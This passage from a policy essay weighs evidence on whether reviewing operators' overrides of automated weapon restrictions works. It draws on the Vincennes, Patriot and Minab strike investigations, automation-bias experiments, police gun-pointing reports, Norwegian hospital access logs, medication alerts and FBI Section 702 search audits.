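Soldiers do sometimes report misconduct in their own unit. In July 2012 Clint Lorance, an American lieutenant in Afghanistan, ordered his platoon to fire on three men with a motorcycle, and two of them died. Lorance falsely reported by radio that his soldiers could not examine the bodies. His soldiers reported him to their superiors almost at once, and a court martial convicted him of murder in 2013. President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

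Lorance had commanded the platoon for only a few days, so his soldiers owed him little, and they had seen the shooting. In the Australian patrols, by contrast, a few men kept information to themselves and a junior soldier's future depended on his patrol commander. Review of overrides is more likely to work if the second approver comes from outside the operator's team, or at least does not depend on the operator or their commander for promotion.

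Internal reports have also helped armies learn. American soldiers in Iraq often shot drivers who failed to stop at checkpoints. In 2005 and 2006 commanders began to require an investigation whenever such a shooting killed or injured an Iraqi. By the military's own count, deaths fell from about one a day to about one a week. Other things changed during that time, so the investigations may not explain the whole decline. Most of these shootings were also mistakes by frightened soldiers, who had less to hide than a murderer, and commanders could respond with better signs and lights.

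Even the Brereton inquiry began inside the armed forces. The head of special operations had commissioned a sociologist to study his command's culture, and some insiders told her about the rumours. He reported the rumours to the head of the army. This led to the inquiry, but only after the main operation in Afghanistan had ended.

These cases cannot show how often a unit's own account misleads reviewers, because neither successful cover-ups nor honest reports that reviewers correctly approved lead to inquiries. IGADF had no doubt that it had missed some crimes, and it could not rule out that one regiment looked better than another only because its members had kept quiet.

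Estimating the rate requires checking cases that were not already scandals. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal tried this for *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five of the strikes they could attribute to the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in towns that Islamic State had held, where civilians may have been at greater risk than elsewhere, so the gap for the whole campaign could be smaller.

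## Military investigations that had machine recordings

Reviewers of the Afghan raids often had little evidence beyond the soldiers' own accounts. In three other American cases, machines had also stored evidence. A cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and two missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026. These cases show whether armed forces read machine records, believe them, release them and act on them. They are not direct tests of a logged override, because as far as is publicly known, no software refused to attack and no human overrode a refusal.

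### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

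The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Aegis stored its radar measurements and many of its operators' button presses on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which sent back its first results on 8 July. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the recordings with what the crew had said. Most of the details in the ship's written report, sent nearly ten hours after the shootdown, were wrong.

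| | Ship's written report | Tapes, as the first missile left |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Military code 1100 and civilian code 6675 | Civilian code 6760 only |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The tapes also showed the source of some of the errors. One supervisor remembered seeing 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. For almost 90 seconds, an operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from near the airport while the airliner flew away from the area.

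Without the tapes, investigators would have had to choose between the conflicting accounts of two crews. Four people on the Vincennes thought the aircraft was descending, though it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, saw it climb, and their captain judged it was not a threat. The tapes also revealed errors in the Pentagon's first account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had initially announced that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists all three claims as contradicted by the investigation.

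Investigators could not tell from the tapes why a petty officer called out that the aircraft's altitude was falling when his own screen showed it rising. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its altitude.

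*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the US Navy's official history, gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline fits this fairly well, because about two minutes before the launch it lists track 4474 at 448 knots, 110 miles from the ship. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the airliner's new number but did not discuss the old one.

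Better recordings might have settled this. Nobody could extract data from the display system that Rogers and his two main advisers used, so investigators couldn't reconstruct what the three did at their consoles. Investigators also seem to have had no recording of the ship's internal voice circuits, and relied on testimony for who said what. In an override record, screen images and voice recordings would fill these gaps.

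The investigation judged Rogers on the information he had, as the Rendulic rule requires, and found that he had acted prudently. It recommended no discipline for anyone. Rogers first learned that the aircraft might be a threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he was fighting the gunboats throughout.

The officer who advised Rogers on air threats is harder to excuse. His console would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without checking. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the officer's last report to Rogers "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure. Crowe thought that altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, and that nobody can double-check every report during combat. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation. Crist and Crowe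 both accepted the tapes, but they disagreed about how much the mistake mattered and whether to censure anyone for it.

Neither Crist nor Crowe was an independent reviewer. Crist's command was responsible for the operation, and Fogarty worked on his staff. Crowe was reviewing an investigation that contradicted his own public statements. According to Cox, the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters to pursue the gunboats, against standing orders, and officials initially removed this from the published report. Crowe had said that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that he was wrong. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a high military honour, when he left the ship in 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*).

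The investigation led to recommendations on equipment and training. The ship's large screens couldn't show an aircraft's altitude, so officers had to look for it on a smaller display. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also suggested making the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically, and training crews to pick out simulated airliners among attacking aircraft.

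The US Navy then set up a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's new displays. Baseline tests found that existing systems did not serve even experienced officers well, which suggests that the problem went beyond one crew. Developing the new displays took years of research, although the tapes had shown the error within a week.

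Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. An operator can therefore overrule a correct machine in good faith, which is a reason to show her the data behind a refusal before she overrides it.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, trusted the system when it was wrong. In March and April, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Another Patriot tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar.

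The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system had classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system was "largely automatic", and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for heavy missile attacks, when people might be too slow, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 missions.

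Even very accurate software could cause accidents under these conditions. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000, about four friendly aircraft would look like missiles. There were nine real missiles, so almost a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. An operator who had learned to trust the software would have little reason to suspect this.

The investigators had less data than those who examined the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It did not explain in its public summary what was missing, and the full report is classified. The shortage was probably not due to lack of effort, since the board spent ten months on its review and heard from investigators for both the Army inspector general and the Air Force.

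A log of overrides alone would not have filled this gap. Nothing in the summary suggests that an operator overrode the software in either shootdown, so the log would probably have been empty. The most important decision may have been an operator's failure to stop an attack. To learn from such cases, a force must also record attacks that nobody aborts, including what the operator could see and how much time there was to intervene.

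The board also found that the equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal "performed very poorly". It called this "not exactly a surprise", because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Better recordings of the shootdowns would not have fixed this, since the evidence was available before the war and the armed forces had not acted on it.

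The batteries also received too little information from other radars. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, sometimes with only a weak connection to its battalion headquarters. An operator considering an override may likewise not know that another unit has already identified the target.

The board recommended repairing the identification equipment, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and sharing more data between air defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major actions, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. More operator control would make restrictive overrides easier and was a sensible response to what happened in Iraq. But the crew of the Vincennes misread the situation while they had full control of their missiles, so more control is not enough on its own.

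### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US targeting data still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

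People approved this target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But software helped prepare the target list, and American databases already contained signs that the site had changed.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. After a significant strike, US forces carry out a three-stage battle damage assessment. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

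Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that staff finished the first two stages within a week, and both pointed to US responsibility. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had reached the same conclusion (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

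A general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike, led a separate investigation announced in March. A US official told CNN that it was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed someone independent of every agency that might have had a role in the strike. One of CNN's sources said that the two could have run at the same time.

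The same source thought that leaders also feared an embarrassing result. In 2025 a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director later lost his job. The source is anonymous and the motive is unproven. Still, analysts who remember the director's departure may be less willing to report an unwelcome finding about an override.

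The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was complex and promised transparency. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. On 13 July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

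In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon again said the investigation was ongoing. As of early December, a month after the elections, it does not seem to have published the report.

Congress may try to use the defence act for fiscal year 2027 to force the release of the investigation report. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is not finished, so by its account the 30 days would not have started. A deadline for override reviews should therefore run from the date of the override.

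### What officials said about the causes

Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many smaller failures caused the disaster.

The intelligence was years old. Satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the military base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The warning was therefore on file for about seven years while the target's classification stayed wrong. An override report could go unused in the same way if it were stored in an archive that the people who maintain the no-strike list never opened.

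Cohen reports that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to a permissive override, although a warning does not block an attack as a constraint does. If the database had required a named officer to give a reason for dismissing each warning, investigators could have seen at once who dismissed it and why.

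An immediate report of each dismissed warning might have prevented the strike, but only if someone had time to read it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a tenth of those had carried such a warning, reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 50 hours. A small team could do that in the days before a planned attack, but one duty officer could not do it on the first morning of a war.

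Officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders manage operations. Before the war, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since the strike added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, and the feature has already found some. This suggests that the check was technically possible and that staff had assumed a safeguard that did not exist, though it does not prove that Palantir had ever promised such a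 check.

Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams. People with direct knowledge said he had cut several by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in total, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These teams map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No team member reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years.

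Nobody can be sure that a review would have saved the school. But archived copies of its official website show that it was next to the military compound, so a reviewer who searched for the site might well have found the school.

The Pentagon declined to answer the newspaper's questions because the incident was under investigation. A senior administration official said that the United States "does not target civilians". United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon also declined to comment on their report.

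### Who could learn from the findings

Central Command restricted access to the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, according to CNN's sources, who said that commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information to avoid mistakes. Later strikes also killed civilians. Outsiders cannot tell whether sharing the interviews would have prevented any of those strikes, but withholding them from commanders made it harder to learn from the first mistake. A force could reduce this problem by immediately sending commanders a short factual warning, such as "check the age of site data", while keeping witness statements confidential.

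Secrecy also made it easier to doubt facts that Pentagon staff had known since the first day. Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, and later suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated. A tamper-evident log could help rebut such a claim, but the public would benefit only if the government released the relevant records or let an outside body check them.

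The army has disclosed more about another attack in the same war. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the army briefed at least three of the families on the results of its investigation in mid-November. The army has not published the report, which is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. The comparison with Minab is loose, because the army was explaining the deaths of its own soldiers rather than admitting that it had killed other people's children. Still, the briefings show that the armed forces could disclose at least part of an investigation to the families within nine months.

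The army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths from an Iranian drone in Kuwait. But its report includes sworn statements from soldiers who had worried about the port's defences, and some of these statements conflict with that conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*. The conflict became public only because the Associated Press obtained the report, which the army had given to the families along with some of the evidence.

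## Evidence from policing, hospitals, surveillance and laboratory experiments

Military investigators can often establish what soldiers did, but not what they would have done if they had expected a closer review. Psychologists have used simulators to test whether expecting a review changes what people do, and criminologists have studied police officers who must file a report whenever they point a gun at someone. Hospitals and the FBI can provide evidence on whether reviewers find the bad cases, because both have logged enormous numbers of sensitive acts by their staff and auditors have checked how well the reviews worked.

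### Does expecting a review change the decision?

Arkin's deterrence argument assumes that operators will examine the facts more carefully before they fire if they expect a report. People who work with a reliable computer tend to check the facts less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, in *Automation*, measured this bias for NASA. She had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

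The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid still helped overall, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

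Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that holding students accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy made them less prone to automation bias.

The result is weaker for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a new reporting rule would not make careless pilots more careful.

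One experiment used a task closer to combat. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with the help of software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse software made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their answers.

These experiments all concern people who follow a machine too readily, whereas an operator who makes a permissive override refuses to follow one. More checking could therefore lead to more justified overrides as well as fewer unjustified ones. But a system that reports only overrides would have put no pressure on the Patriot operators to check, because they followed the machine.

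If only operators who override the software have to explain themselves, an operator in doubt has a reason to defer to it. This protects civilians when the software has blocked an attack, but endangers them when it is about to fire, because an operator who dreads the paperwork may let a doubtful attack go ahead. Arkin's choice to require no explanation before an emergency stop therefore looks sound, and any later questions about a stop should take little effort to answer.

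Skitka and colleagues also found that pairs of people were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had missed and to follow its bad advice. A second approver who looks at the same screen as the operator may therefore add little unless that person has another source of information.

### Answering for the method or for the result

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a certain kind of audience. An immediate override report only partly meets these conditions.

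| Condition | How far an override report meets it |
|---|---|
| People know beforehand that they must explain themselves | Operators know the rule, but may have settled on the attack before the system refused it |
| They do not know the audience's views | Often not met, because a commander may have made it plain that he wants the target destroyed |
| The audience wants an accurate judgment | Doubtful if the reviewers' own command would be embarrassed |
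| The audience asks how they decided | Met only if reviewers look at harmless overrides as well as disasters |
| The audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask | Likely at higher headquarters, less likely in a legislature |

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and once they have committed themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending what they did. A reason typed after the strike, like the one in record 412, is likely to be a defence of the strike. A force that wants the question to improve the decision should ask it before the weapon fires, at least when there is time for a short answer.

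Lerner and Tetlock distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. If an operator checks the newest occupancy report and watches the gates of the school, but a caretaker then walks in and is killed, she has done her job under process accountability but failed under outcome accountability. The Rendulic rule requires something close to process accountability.

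Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability, in which people answer for their method rather than their results, although Patil, Vieider and Tetlock warn of blind spots in that research in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports more mixed results from a longer experiment, in which more than a thousand volunteers forecast world events for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their method shared knowledge more usefully, which helped other people's forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for method alone.

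Pure process accountability is weak in the field because people can comply only on paper, as the Australian soldiers did when they learned which legal phrases satisfied headquarters. Checking results would help to expose such reports, but the results are often hard to find out. An operator may never learn who was in the building, whereas a forecaster learns within months whether an election went as predicted. Reviewers could still use outcomes across many cases, where luck matters much less than in a single case. For instance, they could compare the number of civilians that operators expected to harm over 200 overrides with the number later found dead.

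A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials before agencies rely on it. The same caution applies to weapons. In the laboratory, accountable people do better largely because they check more, which takes time. An operator who watches a target for twenty minutes can open another report or ask for a second camera, but one with ten seconds can do little except hesitate. The volunteers also faced an awkward conversation at worst. Experiments of this kind can't reproduce the pressure on an operator who may fear prison if she fires and the death of her patrol if she doesn't.

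### Police who must report pointing a gun

Police officers sometimes have only seconds to decide. About half of American police departments require officers to file a report when they point a gun at someone but do not fire. In *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, Jennings and Rubado (2017) compared departments with and without this rule. They took 5,141 police shootings between 2000 and 2015 from a database of deaths built largely by volunteers, and calculated a rate for each of more than 1,100 city and county departments. They added census data and a 2013 government survey of police policies.

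Departments with the reporting rule had significantly lower rates of fatal shootings. Jennings and Rubado found no such link with community policing or the racial make-up of the force. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, they estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died over the period if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted the rule. They suggest that officers may hesitate to point a gun if it means paperwork, or may take the rule as a sign that their department is serious about avoiding needless force.

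They also say that they have not shown cause and effect. Their interviews suggest that the departments most committed to good practice are the ones that choose the rule, and those departments may also train and supervise their officers better. The survey recorded which departments had the rule in 2013, but the deaths go back to 2000. Police in Norwich, Connecticut, for example, adopted the rule in about 2009, so a comparison like this wrongly counts the earlier years as years with the rule.

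*Can police shootings be reduced* (Shjarback, White and Bishopp, 2021) avoids part of this problem by studying one city, Dallas, over time. The rule took effect there in January 2013. According to the researchers' newspaper summary, quoted in Grits for Breakfast's *Why txlege should add point and report* (2021), Dallas police shot at people an average of 15.3 times a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 in the six years after it, a fall of 15 per cent.

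That fall of 2.3 shootings a year could be chance, because it is only slightly larger than the random variation one would expect in counts of rare events over these periods. The researchers did find a statistically significant gradual decline, but it began in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. By then, protests over police killings had put departments across the country under pressure, and without a comparison city it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of the protests.

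Before the rule, in 18 per cent of the Dallas shootings that involved a real or supposed gun, the officer had mistaken something else, such as a phone, for a gun. Afterwards the figure was 4 per cent, which is three cases at most, since there were about 78 shootings in the later period. Even so, a fall this large is harder to put down to luck, and it fits the idea that officers who wait before drawing have longer to see what a person is holding.

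A simple before-and-after comparison of police shootings in Phoenix could easily mislead. According to SouthGATV's *Phoenix police must now document each time they point their gun*, the city had 44 police shootings in 2018, compared with a yearly average of 21 from 2009 to 2017. A study the city commissioned on the increase recommended that officers report each time they point a gun. But shootings had already fallen when the rule began. Fronteras Desk's *Phoenix Starts Tracking When Police Officers Point Guns At People* (2019) reports only nine so far that year. Organisations tend to adopt new rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. An armed force that introduced override reports after a massacre would have the same problem judging whether they worked.

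The reports are useful even if they deter nobody. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?* (Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, 2017) compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 cases in which officers drew their guns but did not fire. Without the second group, researchers could not have identified what distinguished the shootings. The number of reports is also manageable. San Francisco police filed 3,130 in 15 months, or about seven a day, according to Police Magazine's *Critics Slam San Francisco Police for Pointing Guns* (2017).

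The police rule is better designed than an override report in one respect, because it covers a step before the irreversible one. The equivalent rule for a drone would record each time an operator opens the override screen, including the times she backs out. These records would also give reviewers examples of justified decisions to hold fire.

The police evidence is somewhat reassuring about the danger of hesitation. Jennings and Rubado found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed, and injuries to officers in Dallas fell slightly. But few of the people police stop are trying to kill them, whereas an enemy unit is. City police also face much more outside scrutiny than armed forces do. If an officer points a gun at someone, that person knows it and can complain, and bystanders may have filmed it. People under a drone rarely know that anyone considered attacking them, and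 those it attacks may not survive to complain.

### Does review find the bad overrides? Patient records in Norway

Hospital staff sometimes need a patient record that the software blocks them from seeing, for instance when a patient collapses in the wrong ward and the doctor treating him has no link to him in the system. Lillian Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that staff must be able to bypass the block in such cases, because access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis. The software lets them through if they give a reason, and logs what they did. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, treats analysis of the logs as the main control when access is unforeseen or urgent. This arrangement is very close to a permissive override with review after the fact.

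Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of one hospital's system and found that staff bypassed the normal limits too often for this to be considered exceptional. They also judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff entered were standard phrases or uninformative.

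Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway. Hystad (2014) cites her figures in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. In one month, staff used the ordinary exception 54,096 times, or 17 per cent of the times they opened a record. That is about 1,800 a day, so checking each one for a minute would take 30 hours of work a day. Staff used a separate exception for real emergencies 67 times that month, and reviewers could have read all of those in an afternoon or two. A force could likewise provide separate buttons for correcting outdated facts and for claiming an extreme emergency, so that reviewers do not miss the rare, serious cases among the common ones.

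Many of the exceptions arose because the limits were wrong. One of the new standard reasons Røstad proposed was for a patient who was in the ward but not correctly registered there, so the software blocked his nurses. The list was out of date, as a drone's no-strike list would be if it still included an empty clinic. Røstad and Edsberg thought that better logs could be very useful for finding such faults and reducing the need for exceptions.

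It did much worse at finding misuse. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Norway's national audit office, examined access to records at four large hospitals. At all four, the software accepted any word or single character as a reason for opening a record. Staff at Oslo University Hospital opened records more than 100 million times a year. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim carried out about ten a year.

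None of the four hospitals systematically looked for snooping on its own initiative. They made few checks, and most of those followed a patient's request. All four told the auditors that their methods were unsuited to finding snooping. St. Olavs had uncovered its cases through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Riksrevisjonen concluded that whether a hospital discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

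The auditors also found that the names in some departments' logs were unreliable, because staff at two of the four hospitals had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. In northern Norway, one person's use of the exception opened the record for 24 hours to other staff, who did not have to give a reason, so an override meant for one person became a constraint change that covered many.

Software can narrow the search. Hystad describes a pilot project in Oslo in which a program scored about 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. But in two surveys he cites, between 13.6 and 17.6 per cent of staff admitted reading confidential records without a professional reason. The surveys and the pilot did not cover the same people or period, and the pilot tested only eight of its seventeen planned patterns. Still,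 the gap is so large that the program probably missed most of the snooping, so a short list of suspicious cases is weak evidence that the rest are innocent.

The same surveys provide some of the best evidence that logging can deter people from doing what they should. In one, 5.1 per cent of staff said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In the other, 14.7 per cent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. Staff are allowed to open records they need and seldom get into trouble for it, so weapons operators who face an inquiry into a death may well hold back more often.

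Combat should produce fewer exceptions than a hospital, because hospital software is built to grant access when in doubt, while a weapon should refuse. But a badly drawn limit could lead to frequent exceptions in either place, and once operators override it every day, reviewers will struggle to pick out the bad cases. Armed forces would also lose the method that worked best at St. Olavs, because patients in Norway have a legal right to see who has opened their records, whereas an army is unlikely to show its enemies an override log.

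### Overrides of medication alerts

Doctors who prescribe by computer see warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they override most of them. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that about 90 per cent were overridden. An earlier review by Poly and colleagues (2020) covered all kinds of medication alerts and found override rates from 46 to 96 per cent.

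In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, expert reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides to be appropriate, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. Many alerts are technically correct but useless, such as a warning about two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years. The range is wide partly because reviewers used different criteria.

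Close agreement between reviewers can be weak evidence of careful review when most overrides are justified. If two reviewers each approved 90 per cent of cases at random, without reading them, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A force that reports how often its reviewers agree should therefore also report how often they would have agreed by chance.

Careful reviewers can still identify the riskier overrides. Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 81.6 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This difference supports the reviewers' judgments, provided that knowing about the harm did not influence them.

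A medication alert is usually only a warning that a clinician can dismiss with one click, so override rates should be much lower for a weapon that requires two approvals. The cause of hospitals' high override rates is more relevant to weapons than the rates themselves, because operators too will stop reading warnings that are nearly always false. Reviewers of a strike would also lack two advantages that hospitals have, since a pharmacist may catch a bad prescription before anyone gives the drug, and the patient is usually there to examine afterwards.

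### The FBI's searches of surveillance data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. For years, FBI staff could search the data for an American only if the search was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The software did not block searches that broke this rule, so an improper search was not an override. Searches were logged, and lawyers from another part of the Justice Department audited them later.

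A Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruling that the government released in 2023 describes more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested in the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and in one batch they searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The audits detected the problem, but only after staff had made the same kinds of mistake many thousands of times, so the possibility of an audit had evidently not deterred them.

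Until the FBI changed its procedures in 2021 and 2022, its software included the Section 702 data in searches by default, so some staff searched it without meaning to. After the changes, staff had to choose to include it, and had to write a reason before reading the results of a search for an American. They also needed a lawyer's approval for large batches and a senior official's approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians and journalists. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every one of these searches within 180 days.

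The number of search terms linked to Americans fell steeply, according to the intelligence agencies' yearly transparency reports.

| Twelve months to November | Search terms linked to Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The first figure exaggerates the fall, because a single investigation into foreign hackers accounted for well over a million of the 2021 searches. It is also unclear how much of the decline came from review. The new default setting probably removed many accidental searches by itself, and prior approval discouraged others. In an FBI audit, the share of searches that met the rules rose from 82 to 96 per cent after the first reforms, which suggests that quality improved too. But a falling count can also mean that staff have stopped making searches they ought to make, and the transparency reports cannot rule that out.

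In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI was no longer making improper searches on a wide scale. He also described a filter in one of its systems that let staff pull up messages involving particular Americans. The FBI had not treated using the filter as a search, so these uses were not approved, counted or audited as searches until Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in 2024. The official number of searches had been falling while staff could still reach the same data through the filter. Reviewers of weapon overrides should expect the same problem and look for constraint changes and the use of maintenance switches whenever the number of overrides drops.

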